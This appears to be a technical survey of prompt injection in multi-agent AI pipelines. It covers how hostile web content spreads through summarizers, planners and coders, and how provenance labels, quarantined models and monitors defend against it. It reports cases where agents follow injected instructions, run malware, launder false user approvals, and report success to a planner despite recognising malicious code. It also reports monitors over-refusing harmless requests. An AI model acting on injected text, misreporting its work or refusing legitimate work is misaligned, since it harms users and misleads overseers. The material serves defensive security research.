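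Agents can also differ in risk without differing in role. The robots in this study had identical roles and abilities. In the standard design, a single call to the model chose the moves for both, and the first robot's observations came first in the prompt. Hostile text in the first robot's observations led the second robot to take harmful actions in all five runs, and in three of five when the researchers repeated the test. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. With separate calls, the attack spread in none of five runs, but this test came before the researchers tried the more elaborate wordings. If several agents share one call, a monitor that treats them as separate roles will be poor at identifying which one the attack came from.

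### Does a central planner make a pipeline safer?

A planner may also hinder an attacker. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, ran 300 attacks on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They tested ten models and several team structures. In one, a central planner assigned the work. In another, called round robin, the agents took turns in a fixed order without a planner.

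When the hostile instructions were in material the agents retrieved, attacks on the same models succeeded an average of 27.4% of the time with a central planner, 56.4% in round robin, and 51.8% when agents handed work to one another as they saw fit. This suggests that exposed workers pose less risk in a pipeline with a planner than in one without.

The planner does not seem to have helped by recognising attacks. The benchmark counts refusals separately from failed attempts, and refusals averaged 3.6% both with the planner and in round robin. The whole difference therefore came from harmful attempts that the agents did not complete. The planner may have kept steering the agents back to the original task, or the central arrangement may have made the attacker's tool harder to reach. In either case, a more persistent attacker might get further than these figures suggest.

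The benefit was much smaller for other kinds of attack. When one of the four agents was sabotaging the work, the attack succeeded about 44% of the time with a planner and 47% in round robin. When the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, the planner made no useful difference, and roughly 80% of attacks succeeded in both arrangements.

Kavathekar and colleagues also call the central planner a single point of failure, meaning that the system's safety depends on it. That is plausible, and PEAR's GPT-5 results also suggest it, but the reported TAMAS results do not compare a compromised planner with a compromised worker. They do show that an uncompromised planner reduces the harm from hostile content further down the pipeline.

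### How exposed are browsers and coders that run on current models?

Exposure would matter less if agents reliably ignored instructions in the content they read. Developers' tests of their own models give some idea of whether the browsing role is still riskier than the coding role.

In early 2026, attack success rates differed greatly between coding and computer use. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Operating a computer differs somewhat from browsing, but both expose the agent to a wide range of content from strangers.

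Later Claude models no longer show such a clear gap, and in the reported figures browsing is no worse than coding. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero for browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. For coding, Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's documentation, reports a success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

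The comparison is rough because it sets one model's browsing against another's coding, and the tests used different attacks. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1% or 2%. In a more general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, also reported by The Decoder, attacks still succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A browser that reads thousands of pages gives attackers many more than 15 attempts.

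According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's published averages show that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% of attacks that hide instructions in outside material. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio should not be taken literally, but it suggests that an agent that reads outside material is at greater risk than one that reads only the user's messages. When the same model had full access and no review, attacks by Trajectory Labs succeeded at about five times the 3.77% rate, so the choice of attacks can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

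In Anthropic's models, the gap between browsing and coding seems to have narrowed until ordinary tests barely detect it. OpenAI's models still show a gap between reading the user's text and reading text from third parties. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than all the models in these tests, so the results don't show whether either gap persists in them. A pipeline's browser may also not run on the strongest model, as with the page reader in Claude Code, so a team that relies on a low injection rate should check that the rate was measured on the model its browser uses.

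### Does the planner need the most monitoring?

Even if the planner matters most, whether to watch it most closely also depends on how often attacks arrive at each point in the pipeline, whether a monitor there could recognise them, and how many resources the monitoring uses.

Some invented figures show how much the frequency of attacks can matter. Suppose that in one year the upgrade pipeline's browser reads 200 hostile pages and passes their instructions on to the planner 5% of the time, or ten times, while an attacker alters the planner's input directly only once. At PEAR's rates for the GPT-5 models, the browser's reports would lead to about 7.6 harmful actions (10 × 0.76) and the direct attack to about 0.8 (1 × 0.82). Most of the harm would therefore come through the browser, even though a direct attack on the planner's input is more likely to succeed.

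The best place for a check in this example is the channel, or one-way message link, that carries the browser's findings to the planner. MESA, a study of where to spend a limited monitoring budget, likewise found that successful attacks cluster on a few channels. A rule that assigned the planner a high level of scrutiny could miss this channel, because the monitor might inspect everything the planner writes without checking what it reads.

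Whether a reviewer will recognize a harmful plan is harder to predict. The planner's output is a good place to notice that a plan has drifted from the user's request. In the attack on worker descriptions, a research question that needed current information would produce a plan with no web search, and an attentive reviewer might ask why. People may also review plans more attentively than permission prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often. But a harmful plan can look reasonable, as when it includes the small extra package that a hostile page recommended.

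The best argument for watching the planner closely is probably that it produces so little to check. Suppose it performs 400 of the pipeline's 20,000 weekly actions. With a false alarm rate of 2%, a monitor that checked all 400 would raise about eight false alarms a week, compared with about 300 for the browser. Checking every plan could therefore be worthwhile even if the planner were only moderately risky.

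Close monitoring of the planner would not justify relaxing the checks on the coder. A compromised coder, like the one Hagag and colleagues tested, can do harm even after the planner has issued a good instruction, and so can an honest coder that misjudges a request. A monitor that watched only the planner would miss this harm because nothing in the planner's output would be wrong.

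## How does untrusted content become trusted on its way through a pipeline?

A team can monitor every agent in a pipeline and still miss an attack, because each agent may handle the hostile text in a way that is normal for its role. In the library upgrade, suppose the team's installer checks each package's signature to confirm that it comes from its publisher. A stranger publishes a troubleshooting page that tells developers to switch the check off, falsely claiming that version 4 of the library won't install otherwise. With the check off, the coder could install a tampered copy of the library without noticing.

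| Agent | What it writes or does |
|---|---|
| Browser | "A troubleshooting page says version 4 will not install until the signature check is off." |
| Summarizer | "Requirements for version 4: signature check off." |
| Planner | "Subtask 3: switch off the signature check, then install version 4." |
| Coder | Changes the setting and installs the package |

The browser's monitor sees the agent open a public page and take an accurate note. A prompt injection scan may find nothing, because the page is written for human developers and contains no commands to an AI. Bad software advice is common on the web, and the browser's job is to report what it finds.

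The summarizer's monitor receives several pages of notes and a one-page summary. If it compares them, it finds the signature check in both. The summary omits the words "a troubleshooting page says", but summaries normally leave out some of the original wording.

The planner's monitor can compare the plan with the user's request. The user wanted version 4, and switching off the check appears to be a step toward installing it. Nothing the planner has read shows that the requirement came from a stranger.

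The coder's monitor receives an instruction from the planner and an action that carries it out. A strict monitor might still flag the action, since switching off a security check is risky whoever asks for it. But developers sometimes have good reasons to switch one off, such as testing a package they built themselves, and the planner has given a reason here too.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression, in which an observation becomes evidence, the evidence becomes an instruction, and the instruction authorises the use of a tool. The paper advises anyone analysing such a failure to find the step where the content's role changed. In the upgrade, that step is the summary, which turned a stranger's claim into a requirement. Many teams would watch the summarizer least because it has no tools.

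### Rewording removes the warning signs

Many filters look for the typical wording of an attack, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. A summary can drop that wording and still keep what the attacker wanted. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that save notes during one task and use them in a later one. In its example, a web page advises resuming a certain workflow in future. The agent saves this as "user workflow memory", so in the next task the page's advice looks like one of the user's habits.

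When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, 93% of the attacks in one set of invented cases led to an unauthorised high-risk action in the later task. A filter that scanned the notes for prompt injection did not lower this rate. A filter for unsafe content cut it to 20%, but also blocked half of the actions that users had confirmed and had no effect on a set of more indirect attacks. By that stage, the notes often contained no suspicious phrases for a filter to find. They were dangerous because they falsely implied that the user had asked for something. Xu and colleagues propose the rule that a summary may preserve information but must not give it more authority than its source had.

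### Summaries drop the source

Even without an attacker, a summary can also omit that a claim is unchecked. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) showed monitors 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each would have been acceptable with real authorisation. In one version, an accompanying note marked the authorisation as a planner's unverified assertion. In another, the note stated only that the action was authorised.

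Removing the warning raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some other monitors showed little caution even with the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the requests when the note did not mention authorisation and 99% when it mentioned an authorisation marked as unverified.

Hu then measured how often ordinary agents drop the warning. Summarizers lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of outputs. Models that compress notes for long-term memory lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. In a full chain of summarizer, memory compressor and monitor, approval of risky requests rose from 5% or less to between 57% and 81%.

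A better summarizer preserved the wording of the warning in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Some summaries stated the authorisation first, as a fact, and put the caveat in a separate sentence afterwards ("Verification not available").

Naming the source was not enough either. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the requests when the note described the authorisation only as "requester-reported", and 16% when the note described it as unverified. The browser's phrase "a troubleshooting page says" might therefore have helped little even if the summarizer had kept it.

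Hu also instructed the monitors to reject any unverified authorisation. This solved the problem for two models, made it worse for a smaller one, and caused Llama-3.1-8B to reject many legitimate requests. The warnings also led to over-refusal in the full-chain experiment, where Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 harmless requests when the warning was intact. Most of these monitors were small models, and a stronger one might handle warnings better, although the DeepSeek result suggests that the problem is not limited to the smallest models.

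Developers can attach each claim's source and status as separate data instead of relying on prose to convey them. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that this reduced the unsupported additions agents made to claims in five-stage pipelines.

### Coding tools that summarize their own history

Untrusted content can become trusted even when only one agent is involved. When a coding agent's conversation grows too long for the model to read, the tool has a model summarize it, discards the original, and gives the agent the summary as its memory. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested this step in nine open-source coding tools.

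Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue keep a separate record of whether each message came from the user, the agent or a tool. Text inside a file or web page cannot change that record. The other five tools (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) merge the whole conversation into one text and mark each speaker with a written label. They do not neutralise similar labels inside files and web pages, so if an outsider's text imitates the user's label, the summarizing model cannot reliably distinguish that text from the user's own messages.

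Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in all nine tools and produced 15 summaries with each, using models from three companies. The five tools that merge the conversation recorded the approval as the user's wish in 87% to 100% of summaries, while the four that keep a record of who spoke never did. In a related test with pi, the approval was recorded as the user's wish 87% of the time when the planted text imitated a user's message and 6% of the time when the same words had no label.

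This can happen even when the summarizing model works as intended, because it is meant to preserve the user's instructions. That may explain why a warning in its prompt prevented only about 13% to 25% of cases. The defect is in the tool's code. Developers can fix it there by keeping the record of who spoke, or by altering speaker labels in outside content before merging the messages so that they no longer work as labels.

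For tools that still merge the conversation, Dabirsiaghi tested a further check. The tool still has the user's real messages, so a program can compare them with everything the summary attributes to the user. If a statement resembles the outside content more closely than anything the user wrote, the program demotes it by marking it as having no known author. This caught 77% of cases and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly everything but demoted at least 72% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. The 77% figure is probably optimistic, since an attacker who knew about the check could imitate the user's style. The 2% and 72% figures are based on legitimate content from only four sessions.

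A false memory does not always lead to a harmful action. In live sessions with pi, the agent first inspected an outsider's setup script and refused to run it. After the history was summarized, it ran the script in three of six sessions. In six matching sessions without the planted line, the agent did not run the script in five, but in the other it ran the script at the outset, before any summary. In one successful attack, the summary included both the agent's security concerns and a claim that the user had approved the script.

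The same defect could appear at any handoff in a pipeline. If a developer pastes the user's request, the planner's instructions and the browser's notes into a single prompt, separated only by written labels, text from a web page could imitate a message from the user or the planner.

### Do models obey other agents more readily than outsiders?

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where one stage of a system accepts another's output without checking it independently. Some of this is unavoidable, since a planner that rechecked all the summarizer's work would gain little from having a summarizer. Trust inheritance becomes more dangerous if a model follows instructions from another agent that it would refuse from a user or a document.

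Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, provided early evidence that untrusted content can become trusted on its way through a pipeline. They sent several multi-agent systems to web pages with hostile content disguised as a technical error. The agent that read the page reported the error, and the system then ran the attacker's code, apparently to fix it. When a user asked for such code directly, GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright 72% of the time. When the request came through a web page, systems using GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the system.

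The disguise may explain much of the difference, because a direct request for malicious code is easier to recognise than a false error report. Conventional prompt injections almost never worked on these systems. Agents also failed to pass on warnings. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the planner, which then ordered it to run the code.

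Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared the routes more directly. They tried to get 18 models available in July 2025 to install malware through a user's request, a poisoned document, and a request from another agent that had read a poisoned document. Seventeen models installed it at least once when the user asked, 15 when they read the document, and all 18 when the other agent asked. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier figures from this study (41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%), which imply a much larger gap between the routes.

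In the revised results, only three models show any sign of trusting other agents more, because the other 15 failed on every route. Llama 4 resisted the user and the document but obeyed the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. A model counted as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so the totals do not show how often each route worked.

Trust may not be the whole explanation, even for those three models. The agent that ran the malware was there only to carry out the calling agent's instructions, and that role may have made it more obedient. The calling agent also passed on the command without the persuasive text that had surrounded it, which may have removed a warning sign.

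No study from 2026 seems to repeat this comparison on current models, but some test parts of it. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacker misleads a worker, which reports its conclusion to another agent that sees neither the attack nor the source. The researchers tested five models from three companies as the receiving agent. These models made no errors in 780 cases with honest workers, but they could adopt the errors of misled workers. When the researchers also gave the receiving models the source, their errors fell to zero, although the workers were still misled.

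This remedy depends on the source being honest, and in the upgrade pipeline the source is the hostile page. Reading the page would show the planner that the requirement came from a stranger, and checking the official release notes would show that the publisher never mentioned such a requirement. But reading the page would also expose the planner to any other hostile text on it.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* reports a separate, smaller test in which warning the checking agent that stored information might be unreliable cut failures from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40. Making an agent quote the original record cut them to 3 of 40, and the difference between the two methods is well within the noise. The warning worked better here than Hu's instructions did, but it may also lead an agent to reject good reports.

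Even without a second agent, a model can also give text different weight depending on where it appears. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often when the instruction was in a repository's documentation than when it was elsewhere. In the study's tool-use tests, agents that resisted an attack usually ignored the instruction instead of refusing it. A team that counts refusals to detect attacks could therefore miss many of them.

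Untrusted content can also become trusted through messages between agents. Attacks sent this way succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system described in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026).

### The confused deputy

The coder is allowed to change the installer's settings, and the stranger who wrote the web page is not. Computer scientists call a program in the coder's position a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user with no right to change the billing file named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write in the directory, so neither permission looked wrong by itself.

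The same failure occurs between agents when one that lacks a permission asks another that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this can bypass many kinds of process, including ones without AI. Language models make it harder to prevent. Hardy's user supplied the file name in a command, where a programmer could add a check. An attacker can now put a request in the middle of an email or document, and it may pass through several agents before one acts on it.

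*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks a planner to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The planner forwards the request to a finance agent without the user's read-only limit, and the finance agent pays. The payment service can confirm that the finance agent's credentials are valid, but it cannot detect that an email from a stranger prompted the payment.

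The coder's instruction looks legitimate because the content has been reworded and its source lost. It then succeeds through a confused deputy problem, in which the system checks whether the coder may change the setting but not whether the person behind the request may.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed limit of the kind David C recommends. In their pipeline, a researcher reads documents, a validator approves actions and an executor carries them out. When they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals, the executor carried out every unsafe action, but it carried out none when it also had to check an independent list of permitted actions. Requiring a digital signature on each approval did not help against an attacker who had the signing key, because a signature shows who approved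 an action but not whether the action is allowed.

The list matched the researchers' own safety labels on all 60 tasks, which would be hard to achieve in a real software project. If the upgrade team sometimes has a good reason to switch off the signature check, its list must either allow this or send each request to a person.

### When summarizing removes hostile text

Rewording can also stop an attack. In one of Dabirsiaghi's live sessions, the agent summarized the hostile guide and left out the planted line. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that attacks spreading from agent to agent weakened when agents had to reword them, but spread further when agents passed on a file or link unchanged.

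Untrusted text probably survives summarization when it looks useful for the task. A summarizer working on an upgrade would likely drop a line telling AI agents to send passwords to a stranger, but keep a line about what the new version requires. A summary is therefore more likely to remove text that is off topic or depends on its exact wording, and more likely to make a short, plausible claim that helps with the task look trusted. The danger increases if the summary has a section for requirements or user preferences, because a claim placed there looks settled.

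A summary can also preserve a warning. In another experiment, Dabirsiaghi gave the agent a history that contained a careful security review of the outsider's script. The planted approval still entered most of the summaries, but the agent ran the script in only one of 40 attacks. The summaries usually included the review too, and the agent gave it more weight than the approval.

A crude attack that reaches the next agent unaltered may alert that agent, but may also lead it to block legitimate work. In another test, Safin and colleagues put an invented approval with a confidence score into documents that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it became so cautious that it blocked 49% of the legitimate ones.

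The researchers then added a cleaning step between the two agents. A separate call to the same model looked for claims that someone had already approved the task and removed only those. False blocks fell to 7%. The step caught 97% of the planted approvals and removed nothing from clean documents. However, the validator approved three of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none, presumably because the forged approval had been the most suspicious thing about them. The executor's independent check still stopped all three.

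A cleaning step is more predictable than an ordinary summary because its designers decide in advance what it should remove. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules to remove forged speaker labels and text that addresses an agent about its task. These rules would probably miss the advice about the signature check, which is written for developers and reads like documentation. But SPILLWAY also removes claims that a payee's account details have changed, which look ordinary but are a familiar pretext for fraud. A software team could write a similar rule for claims that an upgrade requires weaker security.

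## Should strictness follow the content instead of the role?

A rule against claims that an upgrade requires weaker security would catch the stranger's troubleshooting page, but not a hostile page that made a different claim. Designers can instead record where content came from and limit which actions it can influence, which doesn't depend on recognising harmful text. Software outside the models might label the user's request as trusted and a web page as untrusted, and keep those labels attached as agents use the content. The coder could then work freely on the user's request, but the software would block its next action or send it to a human for review whenever untrusted text had influenced it.

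The labelling rule has two parts. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, they are:

- The level of an output = the minimum of the levels of its inputs.
- An action goes ahead only if its level ≥ the level it requires.

Opening a page might require level 0, and changing a security setting might require level 1. A summary of a web page takes the lower of the trusted user's level and the page's level, min(1, 0) = 0, even though the user asked for it, and careful wording cannot raise it.

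The rule goes back to Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model, which sorts programs and data into levels. A program may not write to data above its level or read data below it, because either could corrupt whatever is at the higher level. Applied strictly, this would stop the coder from reading anything based on a web page. The labelling rule for agents follows a variant called the low-water mark, in which a program may read lower-level data but then drops to that data's level. Computer scientists call the general method information-flow control.

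### The library upgrade with labels

Here is the earlier example again, with a level for each step:

| Content or action | Inputs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's note | User's request (1), troubleshooting page (0) | 0 |
| Summary | Browser's note (0) | 0 |
| Planner's subtask | User's request (1), summary (0) | 0 |
| Coder's change to the installer setting | Planner's subtask (0) | 0, but the action requires 1 |

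The labels let the software stop the coder's call to the settings tool just before it runs, so nobody has to judge a stranger's advice to switch off the signature check. Without them, the coder's monitor had to decide whether the change was reasonable, with nothing to show that a stranger had suggested it. The rule is the same for every agent, but most of the calls it blocks will be the coder's, because the coder's tools have the highest requirements.

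The labels must be kept outside the text so that a model cannot reword or omit them. In the study of coding tools that summarize their own history, a separate record of who had spoken provided this kind of protection.

Applied this simply, the rule also blocks the upgrade the user asked for. The planner read the summary before it wrote the subtasks, so its order to install version 4 is also at level 0, and the pipeline stops unless a person approves the order.

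### A model that reads but cannot act

The planner would keep its oversight level if it never read the summary. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this kind of separation in 2023, with an agent split into two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so an injected command may fool it but cannot make it act.

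*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the privileged and quarantined models can work together. Suppose the privileged model needs an email address from a document. The quarantined model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model then issues a call to send a message to VAR, and the software fills in the address when the call runs.

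The upgrade pipeline is already close to this design, since its summarizer has no tools. The weak point is that the planner reads what the summarizer writes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle, each of which gives up some flexibility. In the most restrictive, the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything. A third gives each document to a separate model, which might return only "true" or "false". For a software engineering agent, they suggest a quarantined model.

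The split limits which tools run, but not what they send. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that answers an email. Injected text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in the reply, and the agent sends the reply as planned. When the same agent also labels the values it handles and checks them before sending, it does not send the reply.

### CaMeL and FIDES

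Debenedetti and colleagues combined the quarantined model with labels in CaMeL, a 2025 design. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the parts, which work together as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, tagged with its origin.
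4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool.

For the library upgrade, the program might fetch the release notes, have the quarantined model summarize them, install version 4, run the tests and show the user the summary. It has no step for switching off the signature check, and a hostile page cannot add one. If the program included a step that applied whatever settings the summary listed, those settings would carry the page's tag and a policy could block them. However, the pipeline cannot adapt when version 4 needs a new setting.

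Planning everything in advance is even harder for an agent that uses a browser. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes the whole plan before any page opens, so the system needs ready-made routines for handling cookie banners and failed clicks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it without lowering its own level. If the planner reads the variable itself, it drops to level 0 and loses access to tools that require level 1. FIDES also gives each piece of data a secrecy label listing the people who may read it. Data made from two sources may go only to people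 on both lists.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of injection attacks. The planner ran on GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, and with them none did. The checks were expensive, however, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

| System (2025 results) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
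|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% to 42% when the researchers added label checks to the basic agent. Hiding text in variables raised it only to 50%. Some tasks failed by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent. Others failed because GPT-4o was bad at working with variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%.

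The zero for attacks shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real team would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

### Labels that stop at the edge of an agent

Protecting each agent separately is not enough in a pipeline. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own copy of CaMeL and all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

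The database agent and the planner both stored the hidden text in variables without reading it. But the planner's program pasted the summary into the instruction it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated everything from the planner as its user's request, so it planned an extra step and emailed the data to the outsider.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Anything that depends on a tool's output must be passed in the variables, which keep their labels and which the receiving planner cannot see.

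They then ran 949 attacks on each of five models, in a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several workers. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate copies did so by crossing from one agent to another.

The averages combine very different results for different models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 112 harmless tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points for the two newer models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a little under one point more. A team using such models would therefore complete noticeably fewer harmless tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that rarely succeed anyway. The reason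 to accept that loss is that attackers can design new attacks for a particular model, and a label check does not depend on the model recognising them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero for GPT-5.5 as general robustness.

When CaMeL ran without any policies on the data, hostile text could not add a step to the plan, but it could still change the wording of a message that was going to be sent anyway.

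### Provenance as one of four defenses

Teams can combine records of origin with other defenses. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (September 2026) tested four defenses on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. The first signs every message between agents and attaches a record of its origin. The second filters text entering and leaving each agent, the third limits each agent to the tools its role needs, and the fourth looks for unusual message patterns. Together they reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%.

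| Defense | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the planner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
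| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% as reported |

The averages for single defenses weight each column by its number of attack types, which reproduces the reported 31.2%. Filtering lowered the average most, and limiting tools by role least. But tool limits stopped every attempt to use another role's tools, and they do so whether or not anyone detects the attack.

Signing nearly eliminated attacks through messages between agents, but did nothing about hostile text in tool output, where attacks succeeded most often. Paul and Nandy reason that signing works because injected text cannot forge a signature. That doesn't fully explain the result, because an agent that repeats the text in its own message would sign that message as usual. Either the origin record must have contributed more to the defense than they describe, or the attacks must have been easy to distinguish from normal messages.

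The headline figure has limited support because it comes from one test system. All three models were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and Paul and Nandy reported the highest success rate among them for each attack. They wrote 50 versions of each attack and did not adapt them to the finished defenses. The figures for all four defenses together also average about 3.2%, not 4.2%, when weighted like the others. The comparison between defenses is more useful, because each was strong on some routes and weak on others. A team that could use only one would need to know where its attacks arrive. Paul and Nandy do not report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed, so the effect of the combined defenses on normal work is unknown.

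### When everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to labels is that they spread. Secrecy labels had this problem as early as 1969, under a rule that raised every file to the highest level a user had open. Someone writing a confidential report who looked up a word would make the dictionary confidential. In a pipeline, one web page can lower the trust label on the browser's notes, the summary, the plan and everything the coder does afterwards. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can disappear when models paraphrase and combine text, but that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

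Many of the resulting blocks would be false alarms, because an agent can read a page without being influenced by it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES against a competing tracker. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which the untrusted content had no effect. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the content affected the agent's choices indirectly. The test may understate FIDES's performance, because the team that ran it also built the competing tracker. But Costa and colleagues, who developed FIDES, also say that it does not track indirect influence.

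The arrangement of agents affects how labels spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, without real models, and counted the calls that ended up with a "sensitive" label, which spreads the same way as an untrusted one. With four calls sensitive from the start, about five percentage points more calls ended up with the label when five agents communicated through a central planner than when they could communicate directly. The planner picks up the label of every message it relays.

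Direct links also mean more links to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also slowed the spread, which is a reason to keep roles even in a system that relies on labels. If only the browser reads the web, fewer agents start out with untrusted content. But no arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

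*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) makes a low label less restrictive. It lets a worker that reads untrusted text keep its tools and blocks only the calls that require a higher level. A browsing worker could still search and take notes after reading a hostile page.

#### Passing only fixed-format data

Another reply is to reduce untrusted text to an answer too short to carry an instruction. In FIDES, the planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer contains only one bit, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it.

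How safe this is depends on the question. If the question is whether version 4 uses the old or the new configuration format, a hostile page can at worst make the installation fail. If the question is whether the signature check has to be off, a false "yes" from the page is enough for the attack to succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a milder version of this attack "branch steering", in which untrusted data can select among the steps that the planner wrote in advance but cannot add new ones. A designer who relies on fixed formats therefore has to make sure that no available answer leads to a dangerous step.

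Fixed formats also leave out anything the planner did not request. For example, if the release notes warn that version 4 breaks the payment system, a planner that requested only the configuration format would not receive the warning.

#### Asking a person to release data

A person can also raise the trust label on a piece of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies. Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes it trusted from then on. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

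On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions over the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, while an agent without labels that must ask before every consequential action completed only 24.3%. Labels therefore save human attention compared with asking before every consequential action, and they seem burdensome mainly when compared with an agent that never asks.

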